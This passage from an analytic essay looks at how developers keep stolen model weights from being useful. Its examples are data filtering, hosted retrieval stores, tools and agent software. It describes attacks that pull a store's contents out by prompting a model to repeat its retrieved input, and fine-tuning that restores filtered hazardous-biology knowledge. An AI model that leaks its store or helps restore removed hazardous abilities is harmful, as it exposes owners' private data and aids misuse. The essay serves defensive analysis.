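The computing power needed to recover the lost capability is also hard to estimate without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) solves this problem for protein models by pairing each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. It fine-tunes the filtered model on viral data and calculates how much computing power it takes to match the unfiltered one. A developer could compare that figure directly with the computing power used to train the model.

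The study also repeats its measurements without retroviruses, which make up 926 of the 1,461 human-infecting sequences in one of its tests. Retroviruses copy their genes into their hosts' DNA, and animal genomes contain many old remnants of them. Filtering out all data labelled as a virus can miss those remnants, which is presumably why the researchers repeated the measurements without retroviruses.

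### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hacking data

Evo 2 could learn something about viruses indirectly, from the genomes of their hosts. Programming and hacking overlap much more than host genomes and viruses do. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. It promised to publish the weights by November 4 and has since posted them for download. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 that went through much more training in the later stages.

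During that training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced the improvement to two sources. One was security material scattered through the general data used in mid-training, the stage after the first broad training. The other was security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. For the public release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

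It then measured the effect on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. It passes if it succeeds within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

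| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Developers rarely publish a with-and-without comparison like this. With the security material, the new training raised the score by 57.2 points over Kimi K3. Without it, the gain was 47.7 points, so about five sixths of the improvement came from something else, most likely the general programming practice. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does with unexpected input, run experiments and keep going when they fail. Fixing the same flaw requires nearly all of the same work.

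The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Allowing three attempts also makes the difference look smaller than it is. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the two scores would correspond to success rates of about 54 and 43 percent on a single try. But most attackers can try more than three times, and under the same simplified assumptions, six attempts would raise the success rates to 99 and 96 percent.

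The comparison doesn't show how a model would do if it had never seen any security material. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro inherited whatever Kimi K3 had already learned, and Kimi K3 could already solve a third of the tasks in Moonshot's test. Some of the 81 percent may therefore come from old security knowledge that the model learned to use better through general practice. Filtering from the start might have lowered the score further.

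It might also have hurt Moonshot more. The company advertises K3.1 Pro as a programming model, and it scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. To bring the hacking score back towards 33 percent, Moonshot would probably have had to remove training that makes the model good at debugging, a large part of what its users want.

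According to Maier, Moonshot wanted only to keep a free download from extending what the most capable hacking models can do, rather than make the model harmless. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The removal looks reasonable by that standard, but in terms of theft or misuse, K3.1 Pro resembles the invented System C, whose exposed part already did most of what an attacker wanted.

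Nobody appears to have published an attempt to restore the lost skill in the first month after the weights came out, but that is only weak evidence that restoring it would be difficult. At one byte per weight, the model fills 2.8 terabytes, so loading it takes about 35 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and fine-tuning usually needs more. There is also little to gain, since even a complete restoration would put K3.1 Pro less than five points above DeepSeek's model, which is already free to download. Criminals who restored the skill would also have little reason to announce it.

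### What decides the cost of restoration

If the ability is still latent in the model, the other considerations hardly matter. The Chameleon team didn't need Meta's training data, or even relevant pictures, because the knowledge was already in the model. The hard part was working out which weights Meta had changed. Once the team published the repaired weights, nobody else had to repeat that work, just as one published encoder was enough to undo ByteDance's precaution with MegaTTS 3. A developer who wants to know whether it has removed an ability should therefore try the easiest possible repair before release, including training on examples that have little to do with the ability.

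If a model lacks an ability, an outsider needs training material to add it. This is much easier when the data are public, as with the viral genomes left out of Evo 2's training data. The material Moonshot removed is probably harder to replace. Descriptions of past software flaws are public, but reinforcement learning also needs working test environments that can detect whether an attack succeeded, which someone has to build. Data that only the owner holds, such as a company's laboratory records, would be harder still to replace.

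An ability is also harder to remove if it follows from others that the model keeps. Hacking follows so closely from programming that most of it survived the removal. By contrast, general skill isn't enough to reliably reproduce an isolated fact, such as the result of an unpublished experiment. This may be part of why filtering held up comparatively well in the Deep Ignorance experiments, which removed hazardous biology from a language model's training data. Leaving data out therefore works best for private facts that the model can't infer from anything else. An owner who still wants to use those facts can keep them in a separate store.

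## Knowledge kept in a hosted store instead of the weights

Many companies already use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which they keep documents in a store on their own server and software adds passages from it to the model's input. The software cuts each document into short chunks and computes a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning, for each chunk. It then computes a vector for the user's question, picks the few chunks whose vectors point in the most similar direction, and pastes their text next to the question. The model then estimates p(answer | question, chunks) instead of p(answer | question).

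RAG by itself does little to make stolen weights less useful, because a model trained on the open internet already knows a lot about most subjects. To keep specific knowledge out of the weights, the owner also has to keep it out of the training data. The hosted system can then retrieve that knowledge from the store with each request, which a thief who copies only the weights can't do. One worry is that the thief could supply documents from elsewhere, since a model that can use the owner's documents can use other documents too.

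### Training a model without dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether leaving text out of training makes a model durably ignorant of it. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text per model. From the training data of all but one baseline, they removed a harmless proxy for dangerous biology, mostly published facts about viruses and laboratory methods that would also matter to someone building a weapon. The computing contract for all the training runs cost $476,000.

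The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers that experts had marked as relevant. The strictest version deletes every document that contains at least two of the terms. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version runs a small classifier on the flagged documents and keeps the ones that appear harmless. Even when the team used the classifier throughout, building and running the filter took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

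*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that the word list catches 98 percent of the relevant documents, but that only 44 percent of what it flags is relevant, so more than half of the deleted text was harmless. Judging by the test scores, losing that harmless text barely affected the models' performance.

Measuring what a model doesn't know turned out to be harder than making it ignorant. On WMDP-Bio, the set of hazardous-biology questions that the LOCUS experiments also used, always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would score 25 percent on either version, and on MMLU and HellaSwag.

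| Test | No filter | Word list only | Word list, with the classifier in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, choices shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

The filtered models scored close to chance when the answer choices were hidden, but kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance when the choices were shown, possibly because good test-taking still helps on some of the remaining questions. The unfiltered model wasn't very knowledgeable either, so the experiment can't show how much a frontier model would lose to filtering.

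The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of papers the filter was meant to remove. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best of those safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring out what had been filtered, which suggests that the knowledge was absent, whereas Chameleon's drawing ability had been latent.

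How reassuring this is depends on the attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. It used 305 million tokens, less than a tenth of a percent of what the models were trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this "is not a very large amount". They expect getting good training material to be the main obstacle, and note that the dataset and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to make. That argument seems weaker than the experiment, because the $200,000 figure includes the work of writing the questions, and the papers in the dataset came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research.

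Others have since tried to strengthen data filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. In tests on models with up to 1.8 billion weights, filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger models than in the smaller ones. *DETER* (2026) uses the excluded text during training to make the subject harder to learn later.

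### Giving the missing text back

The most important result in *Deep Ignorance* for a split system is that the filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well on biology questions when given the relevant abstract. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer from memory and a layperson could answer easily with the abstract at hand. The models took the test twice, once with only the questions and once with the matching abstract in the input.

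This result is as useful to a thief as it is to the owner. The owner can restore the hosted system's knowledge at any time without retraining. In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could open a database of sensitive biology only to trusted users. But a stolen model can use an abstract from PubMed as well as one from the owner's server, and downloading papers costs far less than 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

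The test was easy, though, because each question had a single answer in one short passage, so the models mainly had to read. A real virology project would involve choosing among hundreds of papers, noticing where they conflict and filling in what none of them mention. A model with no background in virology may be much worse at this than one trained on it, but the experiment didn't test that. O'Brien and colleagues also observe that if a search tool can find the information, a person can use the tool without the model. That is true for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where much of the value comes from putting the facts together.

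One safeguard, circuit breaking, did stop the models from using the abstracts. It is extra training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes text on a chosen subject. The trained models failed the questions even when given the answer. But an owner who wants the hosted model to read from a store of sensitive biology can't use circuit breaking, because it would also stop the model from using the owner's documents. Circuit breaking also failed, as did every other defence and combination of defences, when the team fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstracts.

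### Models that look facts up

Filtering removes a subject, while a more ambitious approach tries to keep specific facts of every kind out of the weights, leaving a model that can write and reason but has to look up names and dates. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built small models of this type, now known as limited memory language models, in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*.

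Zhao and colleagues first used software to mark the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, each as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts. In ordinary training, the loss L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is summed over every token, so a model can lower it by memorising whatever comes next. Zhao and colleagues left the looked-up values out of the sum. Memorising Napoleon's birth date therefore did not lower the loss, but learning to request it and copy the reply into the sentence did. When the finished model reaches such a fact while writing, it produces a request, the software finds the closest match in the database, and the model continues from there.

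With its database disconnected, the largest model, which had 382 million weights, did worse on two tests of factual knowledge than an ordinary model trained on the same text. In the biographies it wrote, 31.9 percent of the claims were found to be accurate with the database connected and 12.8 percent without it, compared with 14.0 percent for the ordinary model. Its score for completing factual statements fell from 58.1 to 38.5 percent without the database, while the ordinary model scored 52.0 percent.

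A successor came out in 2026. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, replaced the written request with a vector. When the model needs a fact, it emits a marker, and the software uses the activations at that point to search the store. The stored values can be any short piece of text, which allowed a much larger store of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia alone. These are the results for their best-trained model, which has 360 million weights, and for an ordinary model of the same size and training data:

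| Test | With the store | Store removed | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with Wikipedia search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general trivia | 36.9 | 9.2 | 18.6 | 42.5 |
| PopQA, little-known subjects | 50.6 | 17.3 | 18.9 | 33.9 |
| SimpleQA, deliberately hard questions | 21.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| T-REx, completing factual statements | 54.5 | 33.3 | 50.5 | 86.4 |
| FactScore, accuracy of biographies | 33.3 | 16.2 | 11.9 | Not tested |

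Removing the store lowered the model's score by between 39 and 98 percent, depending on the test. On SimpleQA, this tiny model roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o mini when it had its store, but got only about one question in 200 right without it.

General skill seems to survive when facts are moved out of the weights. On five tests of common sense and simple science, the model averaged 55.1 percent and the ordinary one 55.0, while guessing would score 30.7. Zhao and colleagues also found nearly equal scores, 37.8 and 37.7. Neither paper specifies whether the lookups were off during these tests, but most of the questions depend little on stored facts. It is unclear whether skill and facts would separate as cleanly in a large model. Advanced reasoning in medicine or law draws on thousands of facts at once, and a model that has to look up each of them may reason less well.

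This result is excellent by the first measure of a split, which is how much worse the exposed part does alone, but the store may be easy to replace. The last column of the table shows an ordinary model with a simple search over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which beat the specialised model with its own store on two of the four tests. A thief could attach the same search to the stolen weights.

The thief could also rebuild the original store. Each entry in Feldman and colleagues' store is a fact from a text, filed under the vector that the model produces at that point in the text. Anyone with the model can therefore make a new store by running it once over a text in which the facts are marked, and the team has announced the release of its markings for Wikipedia. Running a model over a token takes about a third of the computing power of training on it. Wikipedia has about 3 billion tokens and training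 covered about 90 billion, so rebuilding the store would take roughly 1 percent of the computing power used for training. Like the invented System A, this model is nearly useless for factual questions on the day of the theft, but the thief could repair it soon after with little computing power.

Both teams trained on public text, for which this is unavoidable. With private text, the method has another weakness, because the model skips only the facts that the software has marked. In a check of 723 facts, Feldman and colleagues' software had missed 19, or one in 38, which is tolerable for encyclopedia entries but bad for trade secrets. The unmarked text around each fact also reveals a lot, including the names and purposes of projects. A company with confidential records would do better to leave them out of training and rely on retrieval.

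### Copying the store by asking questions

A thief who has the weights but not the store can still open an account with the service. Every answer that draws on the store reveals a little of it, and a model that follows instructions can often be prompted to reveal more. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* describes an attack that does little more than ask the model to repeat the text that the retrieval software placed in its input.

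*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024) tried this on 25 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and documents, and all 25 leaked. In a separate test using 100 questions, the study recovered, word for word, 41 percent of a 77,000-word book from a GPT about Harry Potter, but only 3 percent of a collection of about 1.57 million words from a GPT the researchers had built themselves.

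The two percentages correspond to similar amounts of text, roughly 32,000 and 47,000 words. In both cases the attack obtained roughly 300 to 500 new words per question, so the share it recovered depended mostly on the size of the store. At that rate, someone could copy a store the size of a handbook in an afternoon. Copying a store of a billion words would take two to three million questions, and an owner who limits and monitors each account would have a fair chance of noticing.

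The simple attack wastes many questions on passages it has already retrieved. Later attacks choose their questions more carefully. The attack in *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) adapts its questions as it goes. *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) targets stores that hold a network of linked facts. Its attacking program maps the facts it has found and uses the map to aim its limited number of questions at unexplored parts of the network.

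An owner can block requests to repeat the input, but this stops only the crudest attacks. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a paper describing an attack that uses only harmless-looking questions. The thief also rarely needs the exact wording. An answer that correctly names a part's supplier reveals that fact however the model phrases it. An owner can slow the theft by limiting the number of questions and giving each account access only to the documents it needs, but the store must reveal some facts to be useful.

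### Planting false entries

An intruder who breaks into the server can copy the whole store without querying it. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called AURA for spoiling such a copy in advance. AURA protects knowledge graphs, in which each node is a thing, such as a drug or a disease, and each edge is a relation between two of them. These graphs can be expensive to build. The paper cites an estimate that Cyc, a hand-built collection of general facts, cost $120 million, or $5.71 per fact.

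AURA adds plausible falsehoods to the knowledge graph. It first looks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge, so that a few additions can affect any question. If one drug has links to five diseases, changing the drug's node is enough to affect all five links. A program then generates false relations between existing nodes, and a language model generates false nodes. AURA keeps the falsehoods that change a model's answers most. Each carries an encrypted tag, which the owner's software uses a secret key to recognise so that it can discard the false entries before they reach the model. Without the key, a thief's model reads the true and false entries together.

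Wang and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions with four language models, including GPT-4o. Systems using the stolen copy answered at most 5.3 percent of questions correctly. The owner's system gave the same results as with the clean graph but took up to 14 percent longer. Programs that look for odd entries detected less than 4.1 percent of the false ones. After more advanced cleaning, about 80 percent of the false entries remained, and accuracy with the stolen copy rose to at most 17.7 percent.

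These results are strong against a thief who uses the stolen graph without checking it. A chatbot that has to give one answer will often give the wrong one. But the method only adds entries, so all the true facts are still in the copy. A rival drug company might still find a list of ten candidate compounds useful if it knew that one was real, because it could test all ten.

The proposal also assumes that the thief has no key and can't afford experts to check the graph, since anyone with such experts could have built their own graph. The assumption about experts is doubtful, because confirming a suggested fact usually takes less work than discovering it, and the thief has to check only the entries that matter for a given question. A language model with a search engine could do much of the checking for public facts. For private facts, the thief could use an ordinary account to check doubtful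 entries against the real service, which would answer from the clean graph. The key is also a weak point, because the running system needs it for every request. An intruder who controls that system may be able to take the key along with the graph, or record what passes the filter.

A similar trick failed inside the weights. O'Brien and colleagues mixed rewritten, false biology papers into the last stage of training to make their filtered models harder to repair. The models became slightly slower to relearn the subject but often scored higher on the hazardous questions, perhaps because they still learned from the false papers how the subject sounds. A false entry in a store is much easier to control, since the owner can see what it contains and remove it with the key.

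### Which facts are worth withholding

Keeping knowledge in a hosted store protects against theft mainly when the thief can't easily get the same facts elsewhere. A thief can find published science with a search, so filtering dangerous biology out of a model makes more sense as a safeguard for careless or unskilled users than as a protection against theft. Private facts, such as a hospital's patient records or a bank's notes on its borrowers, are harder to get, because the thief must also steal the store or extract its contents through the service.

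Even if a thief copies the store, facts that go out of date have some protection. Suppose, for illustration, that a random 5 percent of the entries in a store of prices and stock levels change every week. After six months, only about a quarter of the stolen copy would still be correct, and the thief couldn't easily tell which quarter. The owner's model gets each change as soon as someone updates the store, with no retraining. A thief who wants current facts has to keep querying the service, which gives the owner repeated chances to notice and close the account.

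A developer can't withhold a general skill in a hosted store the way it can withhold facts. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, kept most of its hacking ability even after Moonshot removed the security material. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

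## Hosted tools and services that others rebuilt

Besides documents, an owner can host the tools a model uses, such as a search engine or a place to run code, along with the agent software that connects them to the model. A thief who copies only the weights must then replace the tools or do without them.

### The same model with and without tools

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes several tests that Anthropic ran with and without tools. Chartography has 100 questions about specialised charts, such as wind roses and contour maps. In BenchCAD, the model sees pictures of a machine part and must write a program that draws it. The score, from 0 to 1, measures the overlap between the two shapes. ArXivMath's questions come from new mathematics papers.

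Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that are hard even for specialists. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek's results for its open-weight model V4-Pro. The summary page *Humanity's Last Exam* gives results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.437 | 0.843 |
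| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 42.7% | 60.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| ArXivMath | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.3% | 93.9% |

Tools roughly doubled the scores on the two visual tests. These tools were an image cropper and an isolated computer with standard programming libraries, which anyone can set up for free. The exam also calls for web search, which several companies sell. A thief with the weights of Fable 5.1 and none of Anthropic's tools could therefore reproduce most of the scores in the right-hand column almost immediately.

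These comparisons measure how useful tools are, but measuring what an owner gains by keeping its own tools private requires comparing them with the best free ones.

### Private agent software against free alternatives

Coding is the best area for this comparison because it has plenty of open agent software, which researchers usually call a harness or scaffold. The most common test, *SWE-bench Verified*, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.6 percent in an open program called OpenHands, while Anthropic reported 80.9 percent. The corresponding figures for Google's Gemini 3 Pro were 74.2 and 76.2 percent. The survey attributes these gaps to choices such as the wording of prompts and the amount of computing per task. On this evidence, private software added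 two or three percentage points.

Even that may be partly noise. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three agent programs, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching programs changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks, but so did rerunning the same program. Switching models changed 26 percent. No program was best for all the models.

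Some models were exceptions. One Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in the open program OpenCode than in the other two, apparently because OpenCode did not let the model continue after an answer hit the length limit. A DeepSeek model scored 14 points higher on the hard tasks in OpenCode than in a simpler program.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, take nearly the opposite view, arguing that on long tasks the agent software often matters more than the choice among leading models. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of a set of coding tasks in one program and 34 percent in another. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a separate study that found differences of up to 28 points for a single model.

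The two views are easier to reconcile when the question is theft, because a thief doesn't have to use a bad program. A bad program can make a good model perform poorly, and so can a good program that is badly connected. Liu and Han cite a case where one program scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 percent with a full one. But in the Sonnet example, the better score came from SWE-agent, which is free, and the worse one from a general-purpose program that nobody would choose for coding.

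Zhang and colleagues also give a stronger example, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, with the leaderboard's standard software and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's Claude Code. Liu and Han didn't use that test, and the best model solved about 95 percent of their larger set of tasks, which left little room for software to improve the score. Private software may add more than a few points on longer and harder work.

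The choice of program has a clearer effect on cost than on success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open programs and found that success differed by 0 to 8 points, while tokens used per solved task differed 40-fold. Inefficient software would be a real expense for a thief running a large model on rented hardware, but the most economical program in the study was free.

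One large recent gap in scores involves a feature that only the model's owner can offer customers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 54.8 percent at its "high" effort setting in the standard software, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9 percent at the same setting in software that used two of OpenAI's own features, one that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and one that condenses long conversations.

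OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to customers, so they can preserve it only through OpenAI's service. A thief running the stolen weights on their own machine could see the reasoning and save it with ordinary software. The feature gives OpenAI an advantage over people who build on its service, but would do little to reduce the value of stolen weights.

### Deep Research

OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025, a hosted agent that searches the web to answer a question and writes a detailed report on what it finds. Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open models, gave a team 24 hours to build an open version.

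OpenAI's Deep Research scored 67.36 percent on GAIA, a test whose questions are hard to answer without tools, and Hugging Face's copy scored 55.15 percent, according to *Agents Go Deep*. The copy could search and scroll through web pages, download files and run calculations on data. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* reports that the team had the model write its actions as code instead of filling in a fixed format, which cut the number of steps by about 30 percent.

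The team had rebuilt only the agent software. Hugging Face stated in its announcement that the copy was "powered by o1", one of OpenAI's hosted models, so the team was still renting the model from the company it was copying. OpenAI had also trained its model specifically for web research, which the team did not attempt. The remaining 12 points therefore reflect differences in both the model and the software, and the scores don't measure how much each contributed.

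Replacing the trained model took longer. By November 2025, Wizwand's *Autonomous Agent Problem Solving on Humanity's Last Exam* listed several research agents built on open models, including Tongyi DeepResearch, with 30 billion weights, at 32.9 percent and MiroThinker, with 72 billion, at 37.7 percent. Wizwand's *Multi-domain Knowledge and Reasoning on HLE (official)* lists OpenAI's Deep Research at 26.6 percent. The two lists may not use exactly the same questions, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but open systems had probably overtaken Deep Research within nine months of its release.

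By then OpenAI had a newer agent, ChatGPT Agent, which scored 41.6. DeepSeek reports 60.0 percent for V4-Pro in 2026, well above both and only about five points below Claude Mythos Preview. People can now download an agent that does what Deep Research did in February 2025, and does it better.

### The Claude Code leak

Outsiders got the software for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but not the model behind it. The program runs on the customer's computer, where it reads and edits files and runs commands, and it sends each request to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. Customers therefore always had a copy of the program, but in a scrambled form that is hard for people to read.

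On March 31, 2026, Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, found a readable version of Claude Code's source code. *Inside Claude Code* explains that Anthropic had accidentally included a source map in a release, a file that can be used to turn the scrambled program back into its original code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) identifies the release as version 2.1.88, which Anthropic had put on npm, a public registry of software packages. The map exposed about 512,000 lines of code.

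In a statement quoted by TechSpot, Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that no customer data or credentials were involved. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* reports that a similar file had exposed the code in 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, adds that the company had left close to 3,000 other files open to the public days before the packaging error.

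Anthropic withdrew the package, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub. Because working copies were widely available, programmers had little need to rewrite the program. Many studied it instead and found traces of features Anthropic had not yet announced. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the code covered the agent's architecture, its links to tools and the logic that runs its tasks.

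VentureBeat (2026) called the leak "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property". Liu and Han's results suggest that the code was worth much less than that, at least for getting programming work done. They tested Claude Code against two free programs, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The second of these is deliberately minimal and gives the model a single tool, the command line. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each combination solved, with repeated runs separated by commas:

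| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

Someone who paired the leaked code with the small Qwen model would have solved 10 or 11 tasks, while someone with access to Opus 5.5 and a free program would have solved 37 or 38. On a larger set of mostly easier tasks, Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the free programs, and Liu and Han estimate that the true lead is between 0 and 4 points.

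Liu and Han also ran the slightly older Claude Opus 5 in a Claude Code release from a year earlier, and in a version of Claude Code without its file-editing tools. Both setups scored within one task of the normal one. They cite another study in which 35 consecutive releases of one agent program brought no significant improvement but nearly doubled token use. An owner therefore can't count on frequent updates to make a leaked copy obsolete, although the copy was never worth much more than free software.

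The leak had some value to competitors, who could read Anthropic's plans and borrow its solutions to small engineering problems. But anyone who wanted Claude's abilities still needed an account with Anthropic or one of its partners. The 2023 leak of LLaMA was more serious in this respect, because people who downloaded the weights could run the model without Meta.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape that proteins form with other molecules, such as DNA or a drug. DeepMind announced it in May 2024 with a paper that described how it worked, but kept the weights private and offered the model through a website for non-commercial research. According to MIT's Jameel Clinic, a centre for AI in health, these limits drew criticism from scientists. The limits also gave drug companies a strong reason to want a substitute.

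Four teams had rebuilt AlphaFold 3 by the end of 2024. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August, and the startup Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in the autumn. ByteDance's Protenix and MIT's Boltz-1 followed in November. The rebuilds came out roughly three to six months after DeepMind published its AlphaFold 3 paper in May. Each team had to train its own model, which takes far more computing power than writing agent software. But DeepMind's paper described what to build, and the main source of training data is a public database of protein structures measured in laboratories.

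The first copies of AlphaFold 3 were good. IntuitionLabs' *Comparing AI Biology Foundation Models* reports that Chai-1 succeeded on about 77 percent of PoseBusters, a test of whether a model can place a small molecule correctly against a protein, compared with about 76 percent for AlphaFold 3. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues claim in *Boltz-1* that their model matches AlphaFold 3's accuracy. MIT Jameel Clinic's release post gives less direct evidence, because it compares Boltz-1 with Chai-1, itself a copy. The Boltz-1 release included the code, weights and training data, under a licence that allows commercial use.

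Other developers took longer to match AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, which are proteins that the immune system uses to recognise its targets and that also serve as many modern drugs. EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, writes in its training course that Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, still lags a bit behind AlphaFold 3, particularly on antibodies bound to their targets. According to Intelligibberish's *ByteDance's Protenix-v1 Beats AlphaFold3* (2026), ByteDance's model has since overtaken AlphaFold 3 on these and other pairs of proteins, but AlphaFold 3 remains ahead on small molecules and DNA.

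So DeepMind kept its lead for only a few months on ordinary cases, but for well over a year on one of the most valuable, a difference an average score would not show.

The collection *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* now contains seven open models from the AlphaFold 3 family. Its maintainer leaves out AlphaFold 3 itself because people must still request its weights from DeepMind.

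### Why software is quicker to replace than a model

| What outsiders lacked | Time to a substitute | How good it was |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research's agent software | 1 day | 55% against 67% on GAIA, using a different OpenAI model |
| Deep Research's trained model | About 9 months | Probably better than the original |
| Claude Code's readable source | None, since free alternatives existed | Within about 2 points |
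| AlphaFold 3's trained model | 3 to 6 months | Similar on small molecules, weaker on antibodies |

Agent software is easy to replace partly because users can see which pages it opens and which commands it runs, and a competent programmer can write something that behaves the same way. AI models are also getting good at this. In the ProgramBench test, a model receives a working program and its manual, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that does the same thing. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1's programs passed 87.6 percent of the hidden tests, without using the internet or decompiling the originals. The original programs were open source, so the model may have seen some of their code in training, and private software could be harder to replace.

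If a stolen model is good enough at programming, the thief could even use it to write the missing tools. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote a new set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, a second to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols.

Training a model is slower and more expensive even when the method is public, as it was with AlphaFold 3. OpenAI did not publish its training method for Deep Research, and open versions of it took longer than those of AlphaFold 3, but the two tasks are too different to compare the times fairly.

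Hosting the tools and releasing the weights is therefore a weak split, because a thief gets the expensive part and only has to replace the cheap one. Anthropic's arrangement for Claude Code is much stronger, because the software is on every customer's computer but the weights stay on the server. The leak was an unplanned test of that arrangement, and it did not expose the weights.

An owner could try to strengthen the weaker split by training a model to work well only with private software. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on the records of one agent program lost up to 29 points in another. But this would also inconvenience legitimate users, and a thief could presumably fine-tune the model again on records from a free program. A model also doesn't automatically come to depend on its developer's program. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own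 program and between 19 and 23 in the other three.

### Tools that are more than software

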